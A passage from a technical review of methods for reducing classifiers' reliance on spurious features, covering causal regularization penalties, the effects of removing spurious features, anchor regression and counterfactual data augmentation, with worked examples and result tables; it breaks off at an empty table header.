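Suppose the estimates are 0.5 for a core attribute and 0.25 for a spurious one whose true effect is zero. Despite this large error, the multipliers are 2 and 4, so the penalty is still twice as heavy on the spurious attribute. If the estimates were 0.2 and 0.4, the multipliers would be 5 and 2.5, and the penalty would be twice as heavy on the core attribute. The table compares classifiers whose squared weights sum to 1.

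| Weight on core / spurious attribute | Penalty with estimates 0.5 / 0.25 | Penalty with estimates 0.2 / 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 / 0.6 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 / 0.8 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 0 / 1 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

The theorem covers the case of one core and one spurious attribute. In that case, a strong enough penalty selects the best classifier that uses only the core attribute, as long as the core attribute has the larger estimated effect, so the estimates only have to rank the two attributes correctly.

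With K core attributes and J spurious ones, the right order may not be enough. The theorem then requires, for every pair of a core and a spurious attribute,

(|TE of spurious| / |TE of core|) × η < J/K.

Here η is the ratio of two weights. The first is the extra weight that the best core-only classifier puts on the core attribute compared with the best unpenalised classifier, and the second is the weight that the unpenalised classifier puts on the spurious attribute. With four core attributes, one spurious attribute and η = 0.5, the spurious attribute's estimated effect would have to be less than half of each core attribute's. The conclusion is also weaker, since it is only that the core-only classifier has a lower penalised loss than the unpenalised one.

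### Results with poor estimates

The experiments used the matching penalty. In each dataset, Kumar and colleagues varied the spurious correlation from 50% agreement (no correlation) to 99%.

One dataset had 1,000 artificial sentences. A core attribute determined whether a sentence contained words for fruit or for flowers, and a spurious attribute determined which film genres it mentioned. A confounder influenced both the label and the spurious attribute. In one version of the data, the confounder was recorded and appeared in the text through words such as "good" and "bad". In the other, it was hidden. The table shows the Riesz estimates and the raw gap in the label between sentences with and without the spurious attribute. The gap follows from the probabilities the researchers used to generate the data. The confounder changes the chance of a positive label by 0.69, so the gap at agreement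 κ is 0.69 × (2κ − 1).

| Agreement between spurious attribute and confounder | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious attribute, confounder recorded (true effect 0) | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Spurious attribute, confounder hidden (true effect 0) | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Raw gap, confounder hidden | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Core attribute, confounder hidden (true effect 0.29) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

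When the confounder was hidden, the estimator returned roughly the raw correlation. At 80% agreement and above, it clearly ranked the spurious attribute above the core one. Estimates also drifted from the expected effect in cases where, in theory, the data determine it. At 99% agreement, the estimate reached 0.31 for image rotation, which had no effect on the label, and 0.37 for race in real tweets labelled by sentiment, where the researchers expected no effect.

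Kumar and colleagues compared AutoACER with ordinary training and three other methods. The first two were Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation and Just Train Twice, which trains a second model on extra copies of the cases that the first model got wrong. The third, by Mouli and Ribeiro, sorts attributes into spurious and non-spurious and then adds counterfactual examples to the training data. Kumar and colleagues measured accuracy as the average of two scores, one on cases where the correlation holds and one on cases where it fails.

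On the sentences with a hidden confounder, AutoACER had the best accuracy at every level of correlation and low reliance on the spurious feature. Invariant risk minimisation also had low reliance but was less accurate. On the images, most methods were about equally accurate, but AutoACER relied much less on rotation than the others. Mouli and Ribeiro's method failed to identify rotation as spurious at any level of correlation, so it did nothing to remove the reliance.

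Results on the tweets were more mixed. The researchers used dialect as a proxy for the author's race and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each tweet in the other dialect. AutoACER relied on race the least but was only about as accurate as ordinary training. Mouli and Ribeiro's method was more accurate than either, even though it relied on race more than the ordinary model did. Lower reliance and better accuracy across groups therefore don't always occur together, so a developer has to measure both.

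AutoACER worked surprisingly well with the hidden confounder, given that its targets were estimates as high as 0.70. Kumar and colleagues also set the spurious attribute's effect to 1, and the model's reliance on that attribute still stayed close to zero at 99% agreement. They describe this as a form of self-correction and suggest that the ranking theorem may help explain it. But the theorem concerns the other penalty, and the ranking was wrong in this test because the spurious attribute's effect of 1 was far above the core attribute's 0.29.

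Another possible explanation is that the printed formula does not specify the direction of the change. Let d be the rise in the prediction when the attribute goes from 0 to 1. The penalty is (d − TE)² for an example that has the attribute, but (−d − TE)² for one that lacks it, because the change is reversed. If half the examples have the attribute, as in this dataset, the average penalty is d² + TE², which is smallest at d = 0 whatever the value of TE. Code that implemented the formula literally would therefore enforce invariance instead of matching the effect. Frees and Pollack avoid the ambiguity by writing the penalty as (g(X, 1) − g(X, 0) − TE)².

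Model selection may also have contributed. In the test with deliberately wrong effects, the researchers used a score that rewarded low reliance on the known spurious attribute to choose which version of each model to keep. The experiments are good evidence that penalising differences between counterfactual pairs reduces reliance, but weaker evidence that matching works even when the estimates are bad.

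### Other sources of causal knowledge

The idea of giving each feature its own penalty is older than AutoACER. Bahadori, Chalupka and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Regularization*, minimised

average loss + λ Σᵢ cᵢ |wᵢ|,

where cᵢ is the estimated probability that feature i does not cause the label. This treats weak causes differently from AutoACER's weighted penalty. A feature that almost certainly has a tiny effect, say 0.02, has a multiplier near zero here but a multiplier of 50 under AutoACER.

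Bahadori and colleagues obtained the probabilities from a detector, a neural network they trained on artificial pairs of variables with known causal relations. The detector relies on the assumption that whatever produces a cause is independent of the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect. The researchers also analyzed how an unreliable detector would affect a linear model with a squared version of the penalty. Suppose a non-causal feature has twice the coefficient of a causal one, and the detector assigns probability ε to the wrong answer for each. Even a very strong penalty will then usually give the causal feature the larger weight only if ε is below one third. At ε = 0.5, the detector is uninformative and the penalty does no better than an ordinary L2 penalty.

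The method was tested on two prediction tasks using health records. The first was to predict heart failure from 17,081 medical codes, using data from 3,884 patients with heart failure and 28,903 controls. The second was to predict death among 46,520 intensive care patients. Both tasks were scored by AUROC.

| Method | Heart failure | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Causal penalty | 0.829 | 0.977 |
| Ordinary L1 penalty, equal for all features | 0.829 | 0.977 |
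| Discarding features judged non-causal, then fitting | 0.728 | 0.952 |

A hard cut-off reduced predictive performance, while the graded penalty did not. A clinician rated the 100 most influential heart failure factors from each method without knowing which method had produced them. The causal penalty's factors scored highest for being causal. However, the test patients came from the same records as the training patients, so the study does not show whether the model would perform better under a distribution shift.

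People can also supply the causal knowledge. Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021), in *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, had two students mark words in reviews as causal or spurious for sentiment. They then trained a logistic regression with the penalty

(λc/|C|) Σ wc² + (λs/|S|) Σ ws² + (λr/|R|) Σ wr²,

where C, S and R are the sets of causal, spurious and remaining words, and |C|, |S| and |R| are their sizes. They tested it on ordinary film and book reviews, and on versions that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the sentiment.

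| Method | Film reviews: ordinary / edited | Book reviews: ordinary / edited |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary L2 penalty | 84.5% / 56.7% | 85.3% / 41.2% |
| Removing spurious words | 83.5% / 63.3% | 85.0% / 51.0% |
| Penalising only spurious words | 83.8% / 63.4% | 85.7% / 54.5% |
| Penalising all words not marked causal | 84.3% / 70.0% | 85.5% / 64.1% |
| Adding counterfactual reviews to the training data | 81.8% / 86.9% | 75.2% / 72.0% |

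The list of causal words was more useful than the list of spurious ones. Extending the causal list from 65 to 362 words raised accuracy on the edited film reviews from 65.8% to 70.0%. This test favours such a list because editors reverse a review's sentiment by changing its causal words. A model can therefore score higher on the test by giving those words more weight, even if it still relies somewhat on spurious ones.

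Wang and colleagues also applied the penalty to about 65,000 law school applications, with gender as the spurious feature. Among applicants whom the schools had admitted, the gap between men's and women's predicted admission rates fell from 10.2 to 2.3 percentage points. Accuracy hardly changed, at 79.5% compared with 79.6%.

Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-CaRe*, instead used an algorithm called Fast Causal Inference, which infers possible causal links from patterns of conditional independence and allows for hidden confounders. They describe their penalty as proportional to the difference between a feature's statistical and causal contributions to the prediction. In their formula, though, the causal part is only a yes-or-no mask:

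(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢⱼ × ∂f/∂xᵢⱼ| × (1 − Aⱼ).

The term between the bars approximates how much feature j contributes to the prediction for patient i. Aⱼ is 1 if the algorithm classifies the feature as a robust predictor, and 0 otherwise. A feature with Aⱼ = 1 is not penalized, however large its contribution, so the method does not match the penalty to the size of any effect. The mask also keeps features that merely share a hidden cause with the outcome, because they can improve accuracy. AutoACER is designed to give such features no influence.

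Bhasker and colleagues first tested the penalty on simulated patients. The data contained two causes of the outcome, a symptom of it, a spurious feature that became random in the test data, and pure noise. A small neural network had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.81 on the test data with and without the penalty. The penalty narrowed the gap between training and test scores only by lowering the training score from 0.99 to 0.89.

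The penalty also suppressed the symptom, which was a core feature because the paper's formulas gave it the same relationship to the outcome in both datasets. Under those formulas, a rule using only the symptom would have been right about 97.7% of the time. A mask that excludes effects of the outcome can therefore discard the best available predictor.

The medical tests show a similar drawback. In one, the researchers drew 100 cases from ALARM, a simulated patient-monitoring network, and predicted high blood pressure.

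| Model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Neural network with the causal penalty, λ = 1 | 0.56 |
| Neural network with the causal penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Neural network with weight decay and early stopping | 0.70 |
| Logistic regression | 0.55 |

At λ = 1, the penalised network prioritised the two true causes, cardiac output and blood vessel resistance. At λ = 0.01, it also used easier predictors such as heart rate. The researchers then predicted in-hospital deaths among 500 real patients, again with λ = 0.01, and reported competitive accuracy. In both tests, the training and test cases came from the same source, so the results measure any accuracy lost by favouring causal features, but not whether favouring them helps when the model moves to another hospital.

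## Should a spurious feature be removed completely or only given less influence?

A strong invariance penalty is meant to eliminate a spurious feature's influence on the prediction, while AutoACER matches each attribute's influence to its estimated effect. A developer can also delete the feature from the input before training. The argument for complete removal is that changes in a feature cannot harm a model that ignores it. For example, the reversal in the shop's reviews ruins the sentiment model's accuracy but does not affect the detail model's.

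The argument against complete removal is that it can make a model less accurate. Earlier researchers explained the loss by saying that the core features may be noisy or incomplete, so that even the best model needs the spurious one, or that removal may damage the core features. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) assumed that neither problem was present and still found that removal reduced accuracy.

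### How removal can raise error

Their simplest example translates easily into reviews. Suppose a review's helpfulness score depends on two core features, detail and clarity, and that sentiment depends on them too:

helpfulness = 2 × detail + 2 × clarity

sentiment = detail + α × clarity

Sentiment therefore adds no information beyond the core features. The training set contains a single review with a detail score of 1 and a clarity score of 0, so its sentiment is 1 and its helpfulness is 2.

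Many sets of weights fit this one review perfectly. The same is true of large neural networks and their training data, because the networks have more parameters than training examples. Gradient descent often finds the solution with the smallest weights, so Khani and Liang studied the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Without sentiment, that model has a weight of 2 on detail and 0 on clarity. With sentiment, it has a weight of 1 on detail and 1 on sentiment, which reduces the sum of squares from 4 to 2.

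Substituting the formula for sentiment into the second model gives a prediction of 2 × detail + α × clarity. The model in effect gives clarity a weight of α, although clarity never varied in training. The true weight is 2, so the model's error per unit of clarity is |α − 2|, compared with 2 for the model without sentiment. Removing sentiment therefore raises the error whenever α is between 0 and 4. For example, removal hurts at α = 2, where the model with sentiment has no error, but helps at α = −1, where its error is 3.

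The general condition has the same form. Let w be the model's weight on the spurious feature, and let y′ and s′ be the parts of the label and the spurious feature that come from variation absent from the training data. Keeping the feature changes the expected squared error by

w² E[s′²] − 2w E[y′s′].

Removal therefore does harm when w lies between zero and twice the slope of the best line for predicting y′ from s′, where the slope is E[y′s′] / E[s′²]. A developer can't calculate this slope from the training data, because it depends on variation that the training data lack.

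Removing a spurious feature can also help some groups and harm others. In another of Khani and Liang's examples, the label is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, the spurious feature is z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and only z₁ varies in training. The model that keeps the spurious feature has hidden weights of 2 on z₂ and −2 on z₃. Its weight on z₂ is correct, but its predictions are off by 4 for each unit of z₃. The model without the feature is off by 2 for each unit of z₂ or z₃. Removal therefore increases error for a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and reduces it for a group whose members differ mainly in z₃.

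### Why balanced data do not settle the matter

Khani and Liang show that collecting data in which the label and the spurious feature are unrelated is not enough to avoid the problem. Their example has four core features, the label is z₁ + z₃, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. The two training cases are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). The spurious feature equals 1 in both, and the label is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The smallest-weight model puts a weight of 1/3 on s if s is available.

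In every test case below, s is again 1. The first two cases are Khani and Liang's own test set, and the other two show how the result can reverse.

| Test case | Label | Prediction without s | Prediction with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| (0, 0, 1, −2) | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing s lowers the mean squared error from 0.94 to 0.50 on the first pair and raises it from 0.22 to 0.50 on the second. The labels and spurious features have the same values in both pairs as in training, so no statistic computed from those two variables could be used to tell whether removal will help. The example is tiny and s never varies in it, but Khani and Liang prove that such pairs of test sets exist for any training values of s and the label that are not proportional to each other. Their proof requires at least four core features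 and fewer examples than features.

Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. Suppose the label is again 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and there are two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. With one training case in which only z₁ is present, the smallest-weight model puts a weight of 2/3 on each of z₁, s₁ and s₂. If s₂ is removed, it puts a weight of 1 on each of z₁ and s₁. The hidden weight on z₂ through s₁ then moves from −2 to −3, further from the true value of 2.

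Khani and Liang saw a similar effect in celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. One model received hair colour and earrings as extra inputs, and the other received only earrings. Removing hair colour lowered accuracy among people who wore earrings but no lipstick from 37.0% to 33.3%. It also increased the accuracy lost when the earrings input was changed to its worst value, from 15.4 to 16.8 percentage points. The changes are modest, but a developer who removes one known shortcut should retest the model's reliance on the others.

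### What removal did to each group

Khani and Liang compared models with and without a spurious feature on three datasets. The first contained photographs of people, and the spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings. In the second, each input was a pair of handwritten digits. The label was the left digit, and the spurious feature was the right digit, which matched the left one 90% of the time. The third contained online comments to classify as toxic or not, and the spurious features were 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black". The training sets were small, with 1,000 labelled examples for each image task and 500 for the comments. The last column of the table gives the results of self-training, a remedy that Khani and Liang also tested.

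| Group | Share of cases | With the feature | Without it | Self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos: neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Photos: earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Photos: lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Photos: both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| **All photos** | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Digits: matching | 90% | 96.6% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
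| Digits: different | 10% | 53.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
| **All digits** | 100% | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| **All comments** | 100% | 90.1% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

Removal lowered average accuracy by about one percentage point or less, and it raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points on the photographs and 11 on the digits. The paper's title is accurate, but anyone who cares about the worst-served group would read these results as an argument for removal. The losses also depend on scarce data. The gap between the two models narrowed as Khani and Liang added training examples to the digit task.

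The trade-off is harder to accept in the comment data. Removing the identity terms made accuracy more even across terms, with the largest gap falling from 70.1 to 28.4 points on toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points on harmless ones. But for comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless ones and fell by 40 points on toxic ones, so the model missed far more abuse.

The image experiments do not fully test complete removal, because a model could still recover the spurious feature from the picture. The feature was supplied as a separate input, and removing that input left the earrings and the right-hand digit visible. Even without the extra input, the digit model was 31 points less accurate on differing pairs than on matching ones, which suggests that it was still using the right-hand digit.

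Khani and Liang also proved a result in favour of removal. If an adversary can set the spurious feature to any value in a suitable range, a linear model that keeps the feature always has a higher worst-case error than one that removes it. For every case, some value in the range makes the two models' predictions equal, so the adversary can always make the first model's error at least as large as the second's. When they set the spurious feature to its worst value for each case, accuracy fell to 66.7% on the photographs, 47.3% on the digits and 74.9% on the comments.

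They use self-training to keep the accuracy without the feature. First, the model that uses the spurious feature labels a large set of unlabelled examples. A second model, which never receives the feature, then learns from both the true labels and the first model's labels. In the linear theory, with enough unlabelled data, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first. In the example with detail and clarity, the second model learns a weight of α on clarity directly, so changing the sentiment no longer affects its predictions.

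This also means that, in theory, the second model reproduces the first one's mistakes, including a hidden weight with the wrong sign. In practice, it did better on the photographs, where it kept almost all the worst-group gain and recovered most of the lost average accuracy. On the digits, it recovered the average accuracy but lost most of the gain for differing pairs. It helped less with the comments, partly because the annotators' labels were biased. For example, they had marked "username is gay" as toxic.

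### When an ordinary penalty makes reliance worse

A developer can delete a feature only after identifying it as spurious. A general penalty on large weights seems to avoid this requirement by reducing the influence of every doubtful feature. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested this idea on linear models with three kinds of input: features known to be core (C), core features that nobody has identified as core (U) and a spurious feature (S). The developer can't tell U from S, so an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute weights, or an L2 penalty, which adds up their squares, falls on both.

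In one of their synthetic datasets,

label = 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂

S = −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂ in training, and random in the test data.

A model can put a weight of s on the spurious feature S and reduce the weights on the features it replaces to 1 − s for U₁ and 2(1 − s) for U₂. Any s from 0 to 1 fits the training data perfectly, so the penalty determines which s the model learns. Hong and colleagues standardised the inputs, which multiplies the weight on S by the standard deviation of S, 2.29. The L1 penalty is then 3(1 − s) + 2.29s, which is lowest at s = 1, where the model relies entirely on S. The L2 penalty is 5(1 − s)² + 5.25s², which is lowest at about s = 0.49.

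The trained models behaved this way. The model with an L1 penalty put all its weight on the spurious feature, because using one feature that sums up several others incurs a smaller L1 penalty than using those features separately. The model with an L2 penalty spread its weight over U and S. Both relied on the spurious feature more than a model with no penalty did.

An L2 penalty also shrinks the weights of core features, and can increase a spurious feature's weight. Suppose the label equals a core feature with variance 1, and the spurious feature is a copy of the core feature with added noise, also of variance 1. Least squares gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the copy a weight of 0. With an L2 penalty of strength 1, the weights become 0.4 and 0.2. This contradicts Hong and colleagues' proposition that L2 never increases the spurious feature's weight. They prove shrinkage for certain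 combinations of features, not for each feature separately.

Their own results are also hard to reconcile with the proposition. In a further test, they varied the correlation between S and an unidentified core feature in training, and measured the mean squared error on test data in which S was random. The table also includes EYE, a penalty that combines L1 and L2 and favours the known core features.

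| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Effect-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 4.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

L1 did well on this dataset until the correlation was fairly high, although it had failed completely on the previous one. Its success depends on whether using the spurious feature incurs a smaller penalty than using the features it replaces. All the penalties worked when the spurious feature was correlated only with known core features, because L1 and L2 did not penalize those features. None of the penalties worked in that case when a neural network replaced the linear model.

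Only the effect-based penalty, a version of AutoACER's weighted penalty, succeeded in every linear test. However, Hong and colleagues set the effects by hand, giving the spurious feature 0.001, close to its true value of zero, and every other feature 1. The spurious feature's weight was therefore penalized 1,000 times as heavily. The tests show that such a penalty works when the effects are nearly correct, but not that a developer can obtain those effects. Kumar and colleagues' own estimates were far off when a confounder was hidden.

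On real data, the results depended heavily on the penalty's strength. With coloured digits, a suitable strength removed most of the harm from colour. On MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, strengths above 0.01 reduced the model's reliance on negation words but also made it worse at the task. Hong and colleagues suggest that the negation words were too closely correlated with useful features for the penalties to separate them.

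Janzing (2019), a different paper also called *Causal Regularization*, gives a more favourable result for ordinary penalties. It shows that, under strong assumptions, L1 and L2 penalties can reduce the effect of hidden confounding even with unlimited data. Janzing treats the error from confounding like the random error in a small sample, which is reasonable only if the confounders influence the inputs and the label through unrelated, randomly drawn weights. He asks readers not to quote the result without these assumptions. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out parts of the same dataset, can't be used to choose the strength of the penalty, because the same confounding is present in every part.

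### A dial for the size of the expected shift

Anchor regression gives the strength of the penalty a definite meaning. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, assume that the training data include an "anchor", a variable such as the website, date or hospital that causes differences within the data but isn't influenced by any of the other variables. The model needs the anchor only during training.

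Let r be the model's error on a case, and let r_A be the part of that error that the anchor predicts, such as the average error for each website. Anchor regression minimises

E[(r − r_A)²] + γ E[r_A²].

At γ = 0, the method ignores differences between websites. At γ = 1, it is ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the model must avoid being systematically wrong on any website, even if its errors within each website increase. At the extreme, the method becomes the instrumental variables method, which economists use to estimate causal effects.

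The paper's main example can also be told in terms of reviews. Enthusiasm, X, varies by website, A, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The hidden quality of the product, H, raises both enthusiasm and helpful votes, Y:

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

H and both noise terms have a variance of 1. The causal effect of enthusiasm on votes is 1, but enthusiasm also indicates quality, so the weight that predicts best in training is above 1. The formula gives a weight of 1 + 2/(γ + 2). The table shows the mean squared error on a new website where enthusiasm is higher by a fixed amount for reasons unrelated to quality.

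| Method | Weight on enthusiasm | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 28.00 |
| Least squares, γ = 1 | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.00 | 14.33 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.35 | 6.06 |
| Purely causal, γ → ∞ | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The purely causal weight is completely stable, but it is the worst choice when nothing shifts, and γ = 5 is better for every shift below about 3.5. For comparison, the websites in the training data differ from their average by 1. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in linear models, anchor regression minimises the worst-case error over shifts up to √γ times as large as those in training. Anyone who chooses γ = 5 therefore relies on future shifts being no more than about 2.2 times as large as past ones.

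The guarantee covers only shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data. If the training websites differ in enthusiasm and a new one differs in how its readers vote, the guarantee doesn't apply. A purely causal weight can also fail. In a second example, where the shift affected the hidden variable instead of X, it did worse than least squares at every size of shift.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested the method by predicting 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington from the weather, with the day as the anchor. A γ of about 2 worked best for the worst days, making the 90th percentile of daily squared error 10% lower than with least squares. For the easiest days, a γ below 1 was best. They recommend choosing γ by holding out whole days, or whole groups of whatever the anchor is, and minimising a high percentile of the error. This works only if future differences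 resemble those between the held-out groups. The guarantee also has no exact equivalent yet for neural networks.

### Features a model needs but should not rely on alone

Some features that researchers call spurious are necessary for the task, as the word "not" is for judging sentiment. Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of removing such a feature. They compared two features in sentence pairs from MNLI. One was a pair of exclamation marks that they added to the data, which had no bearing on the label. The other was word overlap, where the second sentence repeats most of the words in the first. Overlap often indicates that the second sentence follows from the first, but only in combination with word order and grammar.

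They fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa-large, on data in which the feature and the label were independent. They then repeatedly found directions in the model's internal representation from which a linear classifier could read the feature, and projected them out. Removing information about exclamation marks made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed information about word overlap, at least on the cases they examined, where the two sentences shared words but the second did not follow from the first. The procedure had also removed features that combine overlap with other information, which caused the drop.

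Balancing the data did less damage but did not make the models invariant to overlap. Models trained only on high-overlap pairs, with every label equally common, did poorly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap did not predict the label in their training data. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two groups require different skills, since high-overlap pairs may depend on recognizing a synonym and low-overlap pairs may require knowledge of the world. After balancing, a classifier could still detect overlap from the model's representation with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% before.

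For these features, the model should learn how each one combines with its context, rather than ignore the feature or give it less weight. The most direct way to teach this is to add examples of the rare combinations, such as double negatives. Changing only the feature is a misleading way to measure reliance on it, because the right answer often changes too. Researchers instead test whether the feature alone is enough to trigger a prediction, but the result depends on the test cases. For example, on sentence pairs with high word overlap where the second sentence does not follow from the first, RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% on ordinary MNLI examples and 56.2% on a purpose-built test set with less familiar grammar.

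### Relearning how to use an unstable feature

Removing a spurious feature also discards information that could be useful in the new setting. After the reversal in the shop's reviews, a model could still use sentiment to reach 90% accuracy, by predicting "helpful" for every complaint and "unhelpful" for every piece of praise. The reversal is hard to discover without labels, but Eastwood and colleagues (2023) show in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* that a stable feature can reveal it.

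Stable Feature Boosting first trains one predictor on features whose relationship with the label stays the same in every training source. In a new setting, that predictor labels the incoming cases. The method then trains a second predictor on these imperfect labels to learn how the unstable features relate to the true label there. It corrects for the labels' expected error rate before combining the two predictors.

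The shop's figures show why this can work. Detail is right in 75% of reviews before and after the reversal. Let p be the unknown share of reviews in which sentiment is now right. If the two features are independent given the label, they agree with each other in a share of reviews equal to

q = 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

The shop can measure q without any labels. After the reversal q is 0.30, so p is 0.10, and the shop should predict the opposite of what sentiment suggests. This raises accuracy from 75% to 90%. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the method works even when the stable predictor is barely better than chance, given enough unlabelled data.

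The proof depends on that independence and on having correctly identified a stable feature. If enthusiastic customers also write more detail, the two features will agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the label. Suppose sentiment is right in only 40% of the new reviews, and detail is also right in all of those. The features then agree in 65% of reviews, and the formula gives p = 0.80. A model that used this estimate would follow sentiment and be 40% accurate, while one that used detail alone would be 75% accurate.

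### Conditions that favour each choice

The likely size of the shift matters more than the small loss of average accuracy that removal usually causes. In 32% of Khani and Liang's photographs, lipstick appeared without earrings or earrings without lipstick. If both kinds of mismatch grew in the same proportion and accuracy within each group stayed the same, removal would give the better average accuracy once mismatches passed about 40% of cases. For the digits, mismatches made up 10% of the original data, and the threshold is about 14%. Removal is therefore the better choice when a moderate change in the correlation is plausible, when errors in small groups are serious, or when someone could manipulate the feature. The feature must also be irrelevant to the answer and possible for the developer to remove, and the model needs enough data to learn the core features well.

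Partial influence makes more sense when the feature has a real effect, or when the core features are too noisy to predict well alone. The developer then needs a basis for choosing how much influence to allow, such as several past sources whose differences indicate how large future shifts will be, or effect estimates good enough to rank the features correctly. A uniform L1 or L2 penalty provides neither, and is a poor choice when spurious and core features are closely correlated. Relearning the feature's role in each new setting makes sense when the system receives many unlabelled cases from that setting before its mistakes do serious harm, and the developer has good grounds for the independence assumption.

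## What happens when the counterfactual examples are wrong?

AutoACER and several other methods depend on counterfactual examples, which researchers usually have to approximate. If the approximation is poor, the model can still rely on the feature the developer wanted it to ignore after training.

### How researchers make and use counterfactual examples

With images, a program can often make the edit exactly, for example by rotating or recolouring a digit. With text, the simplest method is to swap words from a fixed list, such as "he" for "she". People can make subtler edits, and language models can now do so cheaply.

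Some methods, such as AutoACER, use the edited examples in a penalty. Others add them to the training data, which researchers call counterfactual data augmentation. A developer can change the spurious feature and keep the label, or change the core features and reverse the label. Either edit breaks the correlation between the spurious feature and the label. In the shop's 1,000 training reviews, sentiment agrees with the label 900 times. Adding a copy of each review with the sentiment reversed and the label unchanged creates 900 cases of disagreement and 100 of agreement, so sentiment agrees with the label in half of the combined 2,000 reviews.

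*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a procedure that finds the two-word phrases most closely tied to one label in sentence-pair data. A language model then rewrites the first sentence of each pair to change the label and leaves the second sentence, which contains the suspect phrase, unchanged.

### How a flawed edit misleads a penalty

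| Error | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The edit also changes a core feature | Turning a complaint into praise adds useful detail | The penalty favours the wrong weight on sentiment |
| The edit changes the target only partly | "He" becomes "she", but the name stays "John" | The test understates reliance on gender |
| The edited text is unnatural | The new wording clashes with the rest of the review | The model may treat edited text as a separate case |
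| The label should have changed but did not | "Great" becomes "supposed to be great", still labelled positive | The model learns a wrong answer |

A small linear model shows why a change to a core feature is so harmful. Suppose a review's helpfulness score is 2 × detail, and sentiment has no effect on it. The model has learned the correct weight of 2 on detail and puts a weight of w on sentiment. An edit that should only raise sentiment by 1 also raises detail by 0.2. The prediction then changes by

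2 × 0.2 + w × 1 = 0.4 + w.

The correct model, with w = 0, fails this test because its prediction changes by 0.4. A penalty that drives the measured change to zero sets w to −0.4. That model passes the test, but it scores praise 0.4 lower than an equally detailed complaint whose sentiment score is one point lower.

Increasing the penalty makes this worse. If sentiment has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the weight on detail stays at 2, training minimises w² + R(0.4 + w)², where R is the penalty's strength. The minimum is at w = −0.4R/(1 + R), which is −0.2 at R = 1 and −0.36 at R = 9.

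An incomplete edit does less damage to the penalty. If the edit raises sentiment by only 0.5 and leaves detail unchanged, the prediction changes by 0.5w. This is still zero only when w is zero, so the penalty is weaker but favours the right model. However, measuring the model's reliance on sentiment with this edit would understate it by half. Edits that delete a feature are especially likely to be incomplete. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which tests language models' explanations of their own answers, notes that a model may still infer a person's race from their name after the mention of race is removed. Replacing one stated race with another is safer, because the model may then use the stated race instead of guessing.

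### What human edits achieved

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) introduced counterfactual augmentation with human editors in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of about 2,500 film reviews while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Some workers inserted qualifiers, hinted at sarcasm or changed the star rating. The researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2%. They also collected edits to sentence pairs, had other workers check the labels, and discarded about 9%. Each review took about five minutes to edit, and the whole study cost $10,778.

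The table shows the accuracy of several trained classifiers on original and edited reviews. They include BERT and a Bi-LSTM, a smaller network that was not pretrained on other text.

| Training data | Bi-LSTM: original / edited | BERT: original / edited |
|---|---|---|
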